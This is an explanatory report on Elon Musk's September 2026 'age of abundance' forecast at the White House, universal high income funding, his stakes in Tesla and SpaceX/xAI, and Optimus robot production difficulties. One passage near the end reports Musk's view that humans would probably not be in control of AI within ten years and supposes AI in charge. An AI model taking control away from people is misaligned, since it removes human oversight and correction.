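# Musk's September 2026 abundance predictions and his business interests in Tesla's Optimus robot and xAI

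## What Musk predicted at the White House and which companies he runs

Elon Musk is the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot meant to work in places and with tools designed for people. SpaceX has owned xAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot Grok, since February 2026. On 29 September 2026, standing beside President Donald Trump at the White House, Musk told reporters that robots and superintelligence would most likely bring an "age of abundance", meaning a future in which machines make goods and services so cheaply that everyone can have plenty. People would then have what he calls a "universal high income".

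Musk's companies are trying to build both the robots and the AI, so he stands to gain if investors and governments believe his forecast. The forecast could still be right, and he may have invested in robots because he expects them to succeed. But his financial interest is a reason to separate what he predicted from what he sells, and to check how much of each exists yet.

### The briefing outside the West Wing

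Trump brought the heads of the American AI industry to Washington for the day. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the number of executives at 30, and *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the lunch guests. Six companies signed a one-page voluntary safety accord. Trump also signed an executive order that, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), directed the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Afterwards Trump and several of the executives took questions on the driveway by the West Wing.

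The session lasted just under 32 minutes, according to Roll Call's timed transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). Trump talked for more than half of it. Musk spoke for 94 seconds and said 294 words, about as much as Zuckerberg. The first question was who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump began by correcting the term, saying, "It's not AI, it's SI."

Before Musk spoke, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, credited the industry's building boom with a million American jobs, according to the machine-made transcript of a briefing video posted by Christopher (2026), *Tech Execs Try Not To Laugh At Trump On White House Driveway*. Vanguardia's *Musk corrige sus palabras ante Trump y habla del futuro* (2026) reports that Musk spoke after a reporter asked Trump a question and Trump passed it to him.

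Musk began with "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me", switching mid-sentence to the name Trump had made official that day. *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its title from this slip. Musk said the most likely outcome by far was an age of abundance, in which people would have universal high income and not "just universal basic income". He also said that with robots and superintelligence, "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here, including me".

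A reporter broke in: "Not if they haven't got a job."

Musk answered that jobs would change, as they always had. As an example, he said that "computer" was an occupation before electronic machines, when whole buildings of people did arithmetic by hand, some of it to calculate bank interest. Digital computers took over the work, and Musk did not think anyone was "pining to go back" to it. He expected "an evolution of roles". He also said that unemployment had not risen, a point he credited to Trump, and that demand for people was tremendous. He closed much as he had begun, by saying that the most likely outcome was incredibly beneficial, a future that people would want if they could look ahead and see it.

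Later accounts of the remarks differ in ways that affect how they read. *Elon wants f**king socialism* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that reproduces an X post by the commentator Nick Sortor, has the longest quotation. It leaves out the reporter, so the defence of changing jobs looks like Musk's own next thought rather than a reply to an objection. Sri (2026), a Substack user who copied a different X post, keeps the exchange in order, as does Stanciuc. However, Musk said that "being a computer used to be a job", and Stanciuc paraphrases him as recalling that being in front of a computer used to be a job, which loses the example.

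### The reporter's objection and Musk's answer

The people covered by "here" included the President of the United States, the Speaker of the House and several of the richest men alive. Musk was therefore predicting that the poorest person in the world will get better medical treatment than a billionaire can buy today.

For that to come true, machines would have to practise medicine better than the best doctors, and somebody would have to get those machines to everyone, including people who cannot pay. In *Elon Musk*, an article for Gulf News, Hilotin (2026) describes how the technical part might work. AI would supply diagnosis and advice at enormous scale, and robots would do the physical work in places that are short of staff. Hilotin adds that the technology must become reliable, affordable and widely deployed, a condition Musk left out when he said that having the robots and the superintelligence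 "means" everyone can have the care.

The reporter's seven words challenged this step. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer and can lose it with the job. Stanciuc cites American healthcare spending of $14,775 per person in 2024, nearly double the average in comparable rich countries, yet Americans can expect to live about 3.7 years less. Stanciuc also notes that about 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any point in the previous year. The United States already has some of the best medicine in the world, but not every American can get it. Machines might change this by making treatment so cheap that insurance hardly matters, but that argument depends on costs falling, and Musk said nothing on the driveway about what the care would cost or who would pay for it.

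His reply was about employment, and it would meet the objection if it showed that people will go on having jobs. The human computers are some evidence for that, because a machine eliminated their occupation and the world did not run out of work. But that machine took over only arithmetic, and people moved to the many tasks it could not do. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at virtually all mental tasks, and Musk's forecast adds robots for the physical ones, so it is much less clear what people would move to. The example fits the early stages of automation much better than the world Musk forecasts.

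The reply is also somewhat at odds with the prediction it was defending. If roles merely evolve and employers still want many workers, most households will live on wages, as they do now, and it is hard to see why anyone would need a universal income, high or basic. That income becomes urgent if machines do nearly everything, but then the talk of evolving roles is no longer reassuring. Hilotin reduces the conflict by putting the two in sequence, with demand for human labour staying strong during a transition and abundance arriving in the long run. Musk may have meant that, but in the quoted remarks he gave no order or dates for these events, which also makes the forecast difficult to check.

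### Whether he named his own products

Musk probably named no product at the briefing. He spoke of "robots" and "superintelligence", and none of the quotations contains the words Optimus, Tesla or xAI. Mark reproduces a little over 200 of the 294 words in Roll Call's count, so the remainder could include a mention, but Kanchwala, who goes through the remarks point by point, reports none.

Journalists supplied the connection between Musk's predictions and Optimus. Stanciuc writes in the opening sentence that Musk talked about "humanoid robots", but in the quoted words Musk says only "robots". Hilotin names Optimus and notes that Musk has previously argued it could one day perform surgery.

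*Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026), published by Fortune the day before the briefing, reports Musk's view that humanoid robots will usher in an age of abundance. Tesla is trying to sell a humanoid robot, Optimus. It would be unfair to call the 94 seconds at the White House a sales pitch for it, but anyone who had followed Musk's other statements that week knew that he had Optimus in mind, or at least that he wanted it to beat its competitors.

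### Universal high income and universal basic income

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, enough to cover basic needs. Advocates disagree about the amount and how to fund it, but the idea includes a payer, a sum, and a rule that everyone gets it.

Musk uses his own phrase, "universal high income", to mean a high standard of living for everyone. He has contrasted it with universal basic income since at least 2023, when he used the phrase at a British summit on AI safety, though Kanchwala notes that he did not explain how the two differ. On the driveway he did not say how people would get this income, but in April 2026 he had written on X that universal high income, paid in cheques from the federal government, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Hilotin takes the idea to be that AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services so much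 that the economy could support a far higher standard of living for all.

Real income is money income divided by the price level. If everyone receives $1,000 a month and machines then push all prices down by 90 per cent, the same $1,000 buys what $10,000 bought before, so a basic income becomes a high one without any increase in the payment. If this is what Musk has in mind, universal high income is universal basic income plus a forecast about prices, and the federal government still has to send out the $1,000. A person with no money gains from falling prices only if the things he needs become free.

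Alternatively, the cheques themselves could be large. Prices would then matter less, and the question would be where the federal government would find the money. Musk's suggestion in Fore's article that money might "not even matter" points towards an extreme version of the falling-prices case, in which nearly everything is free and income has little meaning. The reporter on the driveway had asked about people who lose their wages before that happens.

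### Superintelligence and the two uses of "Super Intelligence"

The terms used that day are easy to confuse. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people at virtually all mental tasks, which does not yet exist, or which at most a few laboratories are near. Trump's order applied nearly the same term, "Super Intelligence", to everything previously called AI, from an ordinary customer-service chatbot to any future machine that outthinks every scientist. SpaceX has since also used the term as the name of the segment of its accounts that holds xAI's business. The capitalized term is therefore a label chosen by a government or a company, while the lowercase term describes a level of ability.

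When Musk spoke of having robots and superintelligence, he could have meant either Trump's new name for AI or the researchers' term, which sound the same. Transcripts differ even on Trump's explanation of the name to reporters. Roll Call's has "Super Intelligence", while Christopher's, which was generated by software, has "Superintelligence". Musk had corrected himself to "SI" moments before his prediction. If he was still using the new name out of politeness, he was predicting only that robots and AI, of whatever quality, would give everyone superb medical care. If he meant the researchers' term, the prediction depends on machines far beyond human ability.

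The second reading is more likely, because "when you have" suggests something still to come, while more than a billion people already use AI in Trump's sense. This reading also makes the forecast most plausible, because it assumes the most. But it means the promised care depends on a future invention as well as on the means to distribute it.

### Tesla, SpaceX and xAI

Tesla is a publicly traded company that makes electric cars and large batteries. It announced its Optimus robot in 2021 and had it in early production at Fremont, California, in late 2026. Tesla is the Musk company that would sell the robots he talks about.

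SpaceX launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023. It was still a separate company in November 2025, when *‘Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing’* (Boak, 2025) reported on Musk's appearance with Trump and Huang at a Saudi investment forum in Washington. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later listed its own shares. Investors can't buy shares in xAI alone, so those who want a stake in Grok have to buy shares in SpaceX.

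Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, but they are separate listed companies, neither a subsidiary of the other, and each has its own shareholders. His forecast involves both robots and AI, but revenue from the robots Tesla sells goes to Tesla, while revenue from the AI models xAI rents out goes to SpaceX. Even if the abundance he predicts arrives, most of the profit could go to one company and not to investors who own shares only in the other.

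The purchase also explains why reports of the accord name one signatory differently. Basu lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while other reports list SpaceXAI or SpaceX instead of xAI. The business was called xAI as an independent company and became SpaceXAI as a unit of its parent, SpaceX. Tesla is not on Basu's list. Within a week of the briefing, Musk had said that SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI to match Trump's order, although Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reported on 5 October that Musk had set no date for the change.

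## How the abundance argument works and who would sell each part

Musk gave his conclusion on the driveway with very little of the reasoning, but he had explained more of it in July, at Tesla's factory in Texas, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He said an economy is the production of goods and the provision of services. AI already supplies what he calls digital intelligence, but it needs humanoid robots to do physical work. He expects vast numbers of robots, directed by vast amounts of intelligence, to produce a "quasi-infinite economy".

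Each step of the abundance argument depends on the one before. AI does mental work cheaply, and robots do physical work cheaply. Robots then build more robots, so the size of the workforce no longer depends on the number of people. Goods and services become so plentiful that prices fall and everyone's real income rises.

| Step | What it needs | Who would sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap mental work | AI models, chips, electricity | SpaceX: Grok, rented computing power, planned data centres in orbit |
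| Cheap physical work | Humanoid robots and the software to run them | Tesla: Optimus |
| Robots that build robots | Automated factories, energy, raw materials | Tesla, in part: factories, batteries, solar panels |
| Falling prices | Competition among the owners of the machines | No company |
| Higher real income for everyone | Money or free goods for people without wages | No company |

### What Musk's companies would supply

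Of the argument's parts, cheap mental work has the best evidence. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years* (Rogelberg, 2025) cites the expense-management company Ramp, which found that businesses were paying $2.50 for a million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier. SpaceX sells such work through Grok and also rents out its data centres' computing power to other companies. According to the Oman Observer, it is developing an autonomous platform called Macrohard with Tesla.

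Electricity may be the bottleneck. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026) reports that Musk warned the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the industry would soon make "more chips than we can turn on". Tesla already sells batteries, and Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX were working independently on factories to make up to 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year. Panels with that capacity would deliver perhaps 20 to 25 gigawatts on average because of nights and clouds, or about a twentieth of the electricity Americans use now. One such factory would need around twenty years to double the American supply.

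SpaceX also plans to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. In February 2026 Musk predicted on the podcast Cheeky Pint that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. But SpaceX warned in the filing for its share sale that orbital data centres are unproven, according to Particle.news (2026). The analyst Craig Moffett called their industrial logic "thin" in The Information's *Inside Musk’s Merger, Palantir’s Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026).

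Optimus would do the physical work. At Davos, Musk suggested calculating future output by multiplying the average productivity of a robot by the number of robots. The number of robots could grow very fast if robots built robots. A fleet that doubled every year would go from a million machines to a billion in ten years.

Tesla was a long way from this in March 2026, when Musk spoke at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Diamandis asked how far off robots making robots were. According to the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026), Musk replied that Tesla had about 150,000 employees, two-thirds of them in its factories, and that its suppliers employed perhaps one to two million more. He said he planned to hire rather than lay people off, and that output per person would rise enormously. Even a Tesla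 factory with no human workers would have to buy metals and components from companies that employ people.

Cheap production brings prices down only if sellers have to compete. A company that owned all the useful robots could charge slightly less than human workers cost and keep most of the savings as profit. The forecast is therefore awkward for investors. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX told them AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of its potential market. But the boom Musk described at Davos assumes AI that is "essentially free or close to it". SpaceX could earn sums on that scale from nearly free AI only by selling an enormous amount of it.

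Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Musk in July whether his companies would sell robots or what the robots make, and he didn't choose. He had just predicted that money won't matter in 2036, though he conceded that people would need it until then. Prices in general had not started to fall by September 2026, and *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) gives American consumer price inflation as 3.4 per cent.

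### What an hour of robot work would cost

In 2025 Musk guessed that an Optimus might cost $30,000. If it works 16 hours every day, the purchase price comes to about $1 an hour if the robot lasts five years (29,200 hours), or about $62 an hour if it lasts a month (about 487 hours). American private employers paid a little over $45 an hour in wages and benefits in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

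The same robot at the same price could cost a fortieth as much as a worker or over a third more, depending on how long it lasts. It breaks even after about 670 hours, or six weeks, and after twelve weeks if it works at half human speed. Where an hour of labour costs $3, a full-speed robot has to last more than twenty months to break even, which matters because the forecast covers "everyone in the world".

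These figures leave out power, repairs and supervision. Electricity for a robot drawing half a kilowatt would cost less than ten cents an hour at typical American prices. Supervision could cost much more. If one person at $45 an hour has to watch ten robots, that adds $4.50 to each robot-hour, over four times the hourly purchase cost of the robot that lasts five years. If each robot needs its own minder, the owner saves nothing unless the robot works faster than a person. For an hour of robot work to cost close to a dollar, the robot has to be durable and its AI has to be good enough for it to work almost unattended.

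Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that robots will get cheap as quickly as AI has. She told Rogelberg that people have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, so further gains get harder, and that physical machines tend to be highly specialized. She agrees with Musk that labour is heading toward full automation, but doubts his dates. Tesla's answer to specialization is a general-purpose humanoid, a single design that could do many jobs and that Tesla could make in very large numbers. This might work, but the falling price of AI tokens isn't evidence that it will.

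### How the prediction changed after 2023

In November 2023, four months after announcing xAI, Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that "there will come a point where no job is needed" (Henshall, 2023). He also compared AI to a magic genie and said it would bring an "age of abundance", with a universal high income that would act as "somewhat of a leveller" (The National, 2023). These remarks contain most of his 2026 forecast, although he did not yet give a date or offer a product to buy.

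*Tesla's CEO Elon Musk returns to rally his troops* (Hetzner, 2025) describes a March 2025 staff meeting, streamed live on X, at which Musk promised "sustainable abundance". Every household would have an Optimus robot running on a Tesla battery charged by a Tesla solar roof, and the robots would produce goods and services "basically with no limit". Tesla made sustainable abundance its official goal that September in *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), which promises "economic growth shared by all" but does not say how people would get their share. Axios' *Musk* (2025) called the goal "gauzy", and Musk acknowledged that the plan lacked specifics. By then, according to California Insider, Tesla had largely left the solar-roof business, although solar roofs were part of what Musk had promised in March.

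Musk then began to attach dates to his predictions. In November 2025 he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. In January 2026 he said on Diamandis's podcast that robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade and would make possible better care than the president gets, which is close to what he said beside Trump in September. At the Abundance Summit he predicted that the economy would grow tenfold in about ten years, barring a third world war. By July he was saying that money would stop mattering in 2036, near the early end of the range he had given in November for work becoming optional.

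In between, SpaceX sold shares to the public. An anonymous online summary of its prospectus quotes the company as offering "the prospect that we are entering an age of abundance". If the quotation is accurate, Musk's phrase appeared in a document written to sell stock.

Musk's warnings about AI became quieter, though his estimate of the danger may have changed very little. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. Beddoes reminded him that in 2025 he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He told her that the risk was "not zero", that he had decided to "look on the bright side", and that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. When she asked whether he still held to the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary on the transcript page *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he still believes it, but in the transcript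 only Beddoes gives the number. At the Abundance Summit he had put the chance of a very good future at about 80 per cent or higher. That leaves up to about 20 per cent for all other outcomes, which is not far from his 2025 estimate, although many of those outcomes are milder than extinction.

His view of regulation changed more. In 2023 he said that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023). In 2026 he wanted rival AI companies to test each other's new models for a week or two before release, and he wanted the government to step in only if a company ignored a danger the others had found.

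He also told Beddoes that humans would probably not be in control in ten years' time. This adds a condition to the abundance argument that his shorter versions leave out. If AI is in charge, the machines' owners, the tax laws and the Treasury's cheques matter only as long as the AI goes along with them. Musk says builders should give AI good values, above all curiosity and a concern for truth, and he thinks such an AI would probably want people to prosper. He is hoping that AI will be safe, and cheaper robots would not make that more likely.

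### Where the money for the cheques would come from

Musk proposed federal checks in April 2026 and said in July where the money would come from. When Beddoes asked whether he should pay more tax to fund a universal income, he said the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks" and create the money by changing an entry in a database. Barrington notes that Musk gave no amount, eligibility rules or timetable. The Treasury also can't spend money that Congress has not authorized.

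Beddoes objected that this would cause inflation. Musk replied that inflation is the ratio of money to goods and services, so the government can safely create money as long as output grows faster. Economists write the relation as P = MV/Y, where P is the price level, M the stock of money, V the number of times each dollar changes hands in a year, and Y real output. If V stays constant and M and Y both grow tenfold, prices stay the same.

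Musk's forecast of tenfold growth in ten years, or about 26 per cent a year, can be used to estimate the size of the cheques. The broad US money supply, M2, was a little over $22 trillion in late 2025. If it grew by 26 per cent, and all the new money went out as cheques instead of being created through bank lending, as most money is now, each American would get about $17,000 in the first year. Ten years later the cheque would be about $170,000 at unchanged prices. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5 per cent, the same calculation gives about $1,600 per person a year.

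The idea is not absurd, but it depends on the boom coming first, and people may lose their wages before then. The cheques would also leave a wide gap between those who live on them and everyone else. American output per person is about $90,000 a year, so $17,000 is less than a fifth of that, and the proportion stays the same if both grow at 26 per cent. The rest of the income would go to people who still have jobs or who own the machines.

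The same growth also cannot both pay for the cheques and bring prices down. If the Treasury creates enough money to match the extra output, prices stay where they are. If it creates less, prices fall but the cheques are smaller. Musk predicts deflation, which can be harmful. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* explains that people put off purchases when they expect lower prices, and borrowers have to repay old loans in dollars that are worth more. Larger cheques would be the natural remedy, so his plan is consistent on this point.

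The basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist supports paying everyone but thinks Musk has the funding wrong. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), he calls the no-inflation claim possible but "wishful thinking", because a government can't count on it every year. He would tax wealthier people so that they spend less when recipients spend more. He also sees no need to wait for robots. He and Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 per cent of GDP, down from over 9 per cent half a century ago.

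Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) opposes the payment itself. The article argues that machines have been replacing workers for about 300 years without making jobs scarce, and that people will still want to deal with other people. Generous cheques would therefore keep workers at home just when they should be moving to new jobs. There is some evidence that payments discourage work, but it is weaker than the article suggests. In a study backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, people with low incomes who received $1,000 payments worked only slightly less and spent most of the money on necessities, according to MishTalk. A much larger payment might have a much larger effect. But the objection applies mainly to the years before machines can do every job better, as Musk forecasts, because after that it would hardly matter if people stopped working.

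### Who would own the machines

The investor Vinod Khosla, who also has a large financial stake in AI, accepts that the technology could produce abundance. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Khosla replied to Musk that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla worries that AI replaces human brainpower, whereas earlier technologies amplified it, so wages could fall while the gains go to a small elite. He favours a universal basic income but does not predict that governments will adopt one.

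Marinescu thinks people should agree on a tax before anyone knows who will get rich from AI. In *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026), she worries that those who do will later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" Musk says he expects to pay "many trillions in tax" and is fine with that. He says he pays about 45 per cent on his stock options and that estate tax will take roughly half of what remains when he dies. But American law does not tax gains on shares until their owner sells them, so his wealth can grow for decades before most of that money reaches the Treasury. He also told Beddoes that taxation will become "somewhat irrelevant" along with money, which makes it hard to tell how much he is counting on taxes.

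Shared ownership could achieve some of what a tax would. Altman used to favour basic income but now suggests giving everyone "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". People would then receive part of the profits directly, so their income would rise with the machines' output even if wages disappeared. When Beddoes raised the idea of giving people shares in Tesla and SpaceX, Musk said "Sure" and added that he had taken SpaceX public partly so that ordinary people could own a piece of it. However, a listing only lets people buy shares, and those who live from wage to wage can't afford many. Altman's plan would include them because the shares would be free, but somebody would have to give up part of what they own, or the companies would have to dilute existing shares by issuing new ones.

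### Land and other things robots cannot make

eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that X users responded to Musk's April post by asking how everyone could afford a penthouse. Robots could make a penthouse very cheap to build, but they can't put everyone on the top floor or add land in the middle of Manhattan. If food and clothing became nearly free, people would have more money left to bid for good locations, which would raise their price. Some of the abundance would go to landowners, even those who own no robots.

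Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Widerquist says that after half a century of automation and growth, middle-class Americans have a few more gadgets but a harder time paying for rent, education and medical care. Scarce land is only one cause. Building rules also keep homes expensive, and schools and hospitals depend on human labour, which Musk's robots might replace.

The best reply is that much of what people want from a location is not in fixed supply. Cheap construction could add floors and whole new districts, and if nobody had to commute, land far from cities would be worth more to live on. A government could also tax the value of land and pay out the proceeds to everyone, which would give the public some of the gains that would otherwise go to landowners. Economists have long liked this tax because it does not reduce the supply of land. But Congress would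 have to pass it over landowners' objections.

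## The Optimus robot: what it could do and how many were being built

Robot labor is cheap only if each robot lasts for years and needs almost no supervision. When Musk spoke at the White House in September 2026, Optimus met neither condition. Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, but their hands were too fragile for sustained use, and staff closely supervised the robots working in its factories.

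The Information made these details public on 25 September, four days before the briefing, in *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Tesla gave its own account in its third-quarter report and earnings call on 21 October. It published no production figure, but Musk and his engineers' comments on the hands and the AI agreed with the leaks.

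### How the robot sees and moves

The version Tesla was building in late 2026, known as V3 or Gen 3, has 37 joints, according to IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). Electric motors drive the joints through gears, which convert a small motor's fast but weak rotation into the slow, forceful movement an arm or leg needs.

*Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up* (Zafar, 2026) relays a Taiwanese report that Tesla was working with suppliers in Taiwan on joint modules and harmonic reducers, which are compact gears common in robot arms. Each reducer has a thin, flexible steel cup, toothed on the outside, inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, a full turn of the motor moves the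 cup by two teeth, so the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times the turning force.

The drawback is wear, because the cup bends twice with every turn of the motor. At 3,000 turns a minute it bends 360,000 times an hour, and a tiny flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. In mid-2025 Digitimes listed short-lived transmissions among Optimus's main faults, along with overheating joint motors and weak batteries. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on the October 2026 call an Optimus engineer was still worried about the reliability of the custom gears.

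A chip in the robot's body runs a neural network, a program trained on examples instead of written as rules by an engineer. The network uses the latest camera images and joint positions to compute the next small movement for each motor. It repeats this many times a second, so it can correct a reach that is going wrong.

Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip in Optimus around April 2027. According to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, AI5 has about ten times the computing power of its predecessor, AI4. In December, EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported that production of the chip would start in the second quarter of 2027, which could be as late as June. A faster chip can run a larger neural network without slowing the robot's reactions, but the network still has to be trained.

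### Why the hands are hard

Musk told investors that the hand was the main hardware problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear. A soft fingertip moulds to the shape of an egg or a cable and spreads the pressure, so it can grip firmly without crushing the object, but soft materials tear and wear away. Human fingertips also wear but grow new skin, whereas someone has to replace a robot's worn parts.

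The touch sensors make this worse because they have to sit close to the surface that wears out. *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week* (Gil, 2026) reports, citing The Information's sources, that some of the sensors were unreliable and that a failed sensor could mean replacing the whole hand. Tesla has therefore developed a replaceable "sensing glove" that holds the sensors, and it plans to include the glove in next year's model. This is a sensible fix for the sensors, but it does nothing for the gears and joints underneath.

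Each hand and forearm also contains more than 100 screws and other small parts that workers have to fit manually. This may not be a serious obstacle to mass production. At 30 seconds a part, fitting 200 parts takes an hour and 40 minutes per robot, so about 830 people working 40-hour weeks, a tiny part of Tesla's workforce, could keep up with 20,000 robots a week. Precision looks like the bigger worry, since Gil reports that machines on the line did not always align the parts of hands and joints properly, so more of the finished robots needed repairs.

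Durability has the largest effect on the robot's economics. Musk said in October that Tesla had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. He did not say that current robots last only a month, but a robot that wore out that quickly would cost more per hour than an American worker, even at the $30,000 price he guessed.

### One job at a time

In September 2026, Optimus could not reliably generalise, meaning use what it had learned on one task to do another that it had not practised. A person who has learned to load one dishwasher, by contrast, can load almost any other. According to Gil, Tesla still had to program and train the robot for each job, and a basic task took several days to learn. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, adds that this was after hundreds of thousands of hours of training data.

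Tesla had sounded more confident in July, when it said Optimus would be the first humanoid robot to learn to work without being programmed, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). The two accounts can both be true, because a network can learn a job by watching and still have to learn every new job separately.

The case for buying a humanoid robot is that it can switch between jobs, which Optimus did badly. It needed several days for each task, and jobs differ between factories and often change within one. The delay might not matter much if thousands of robots did the same task, because Tesla has to train the network only once and can then copy it to every machine. But for a single repetitive job, a buyer can already get an ordinary industrial robot, which is usually faster and more precise and can't fall over.

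Suppose a robot performs one action every ten seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it fails about 29 times per shift. A person supervising ten such robots would have to step in about every 100 seconds. At 99.9 per cent, they would have to step in about every 17 minutes, which one person could probably manage. A robot that looks nearly perfect in a short video may still need too much attention to save its owner money.

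### Several hundred a week

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026, when it was testing small batches, and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000. Most of the robots stayed with Tesla for testing, training and data collection. The company limited those in its factories to specific tasks in tightly controlled, supervised areas. It planned to sell a different version from V3, one that would have to meet stricter durability standards.

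In its third-quarter report, Tesla announced that production had begun on the high-volume Optimus line at Fremont, in space it had cleared by ending Model S and Model X production. It called these the first production-quality robots and said the process was suitable for a commercial product. But 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the report gave no output, orders or sales for Optimus and left its production capacity blank. Hale (2026) noted on 6 December, in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, that the capacity was still listed only as a dash.

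The estimate of several hundred a week therefore comes from unnamed sources. In November IT之家 also reported hundreds a week, about ten times the second-quarter rate. This looks like the same estimate, so it is little help in judging whether output had risen since August.

Musk said on the call that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line capable of building a million robots a year, but that reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). If "several hundred" a week means 300 to 500, Tesla was building 15,600 to 26,000 a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the target. It would have to increase output about 40 to 65 times, which takes between five and six doublings. Reaching the target by the end of 2027 would mean doubling output every two and a half to three months.

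Tesla had recently done better than that, with a tenfold rise in a few months. But going from 40 a week to 400 is much easier than going from 2,000 to 20,000, because at the higher rate every supplier has to grow too. Lambert reports that suppliers were already struggling to maintain quality at volume. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says production will move only as fast as the slowest of the 10,000 things that have to go right (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*).

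The number of parts affects quality as well as speed. If each of 10,000 parts has a 99.99 per cent chance of being sound, only about 37 per cent of robots will have no faulty parts. If the chance is 99.999 per cent, the share rises to 90 per cent. Carmakers routinely solve such problems, and Tesla has done so before. But its engineers were still changing the robot's design in October, and a changed part can introduce new faults.

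Meanwhile Tesla was preparing to make Optimus on a much larger scale, in a building of more than seven million square feet that it was putting up beside its Texas car factory. IT之家 reports that about 65 per cent of the main structure was in place by 18 November. Tesla's long-term plan is to make ten million robots a year in Texas.

### The Optimus Academy

Tesla uses recordings from its cars on the road to improve its driving software. Optimus has no comparable fleet in use, so Musk plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise a wide range of tasks in what he calls an Optimus Academy.

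Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that the robots first watch humans perform tasks, and Business Insider reported that trainers at Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record their work. A network trained this way learns to predict what a person would do next. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and training strengthens those that succeed. This practice happens both in simulation and on real robots. Simulation costs little and doesn't damage hardware, but it reproduces soft objects, friction and slipping fingers poorly, so Tesla also wants thousands of real robot hands.

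If 10,000 robots practised at the Academy for 16 hours a day, they would log 160,000 hours daily, so within a few days they could match the hundreds of thousands of hours that Tangermann says Tesla had already used. The data would also include the robots' own mistakes, which recordings of skilled people mostly lack. This is a good reason to think Optimus will improve. It is harder to say how far it will generalise, since Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the design of the AI itself.

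At August's rate of 300 to 500 a week, Tesla would need 20 to 33 weeks to build the first 10,000 robots, even if it used none for anything else. Tesla would also have to pay for the robots itself, whereas drivers bought the cars that collect its road data. At $30,000 each, 10,000 to 20,000 robots would cost $300 million to $600 million, and early ones probably cost more. Fragile hands would add to the cost, because robots wear out while practicing just as they do at work.

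### What Musk promised and what happened

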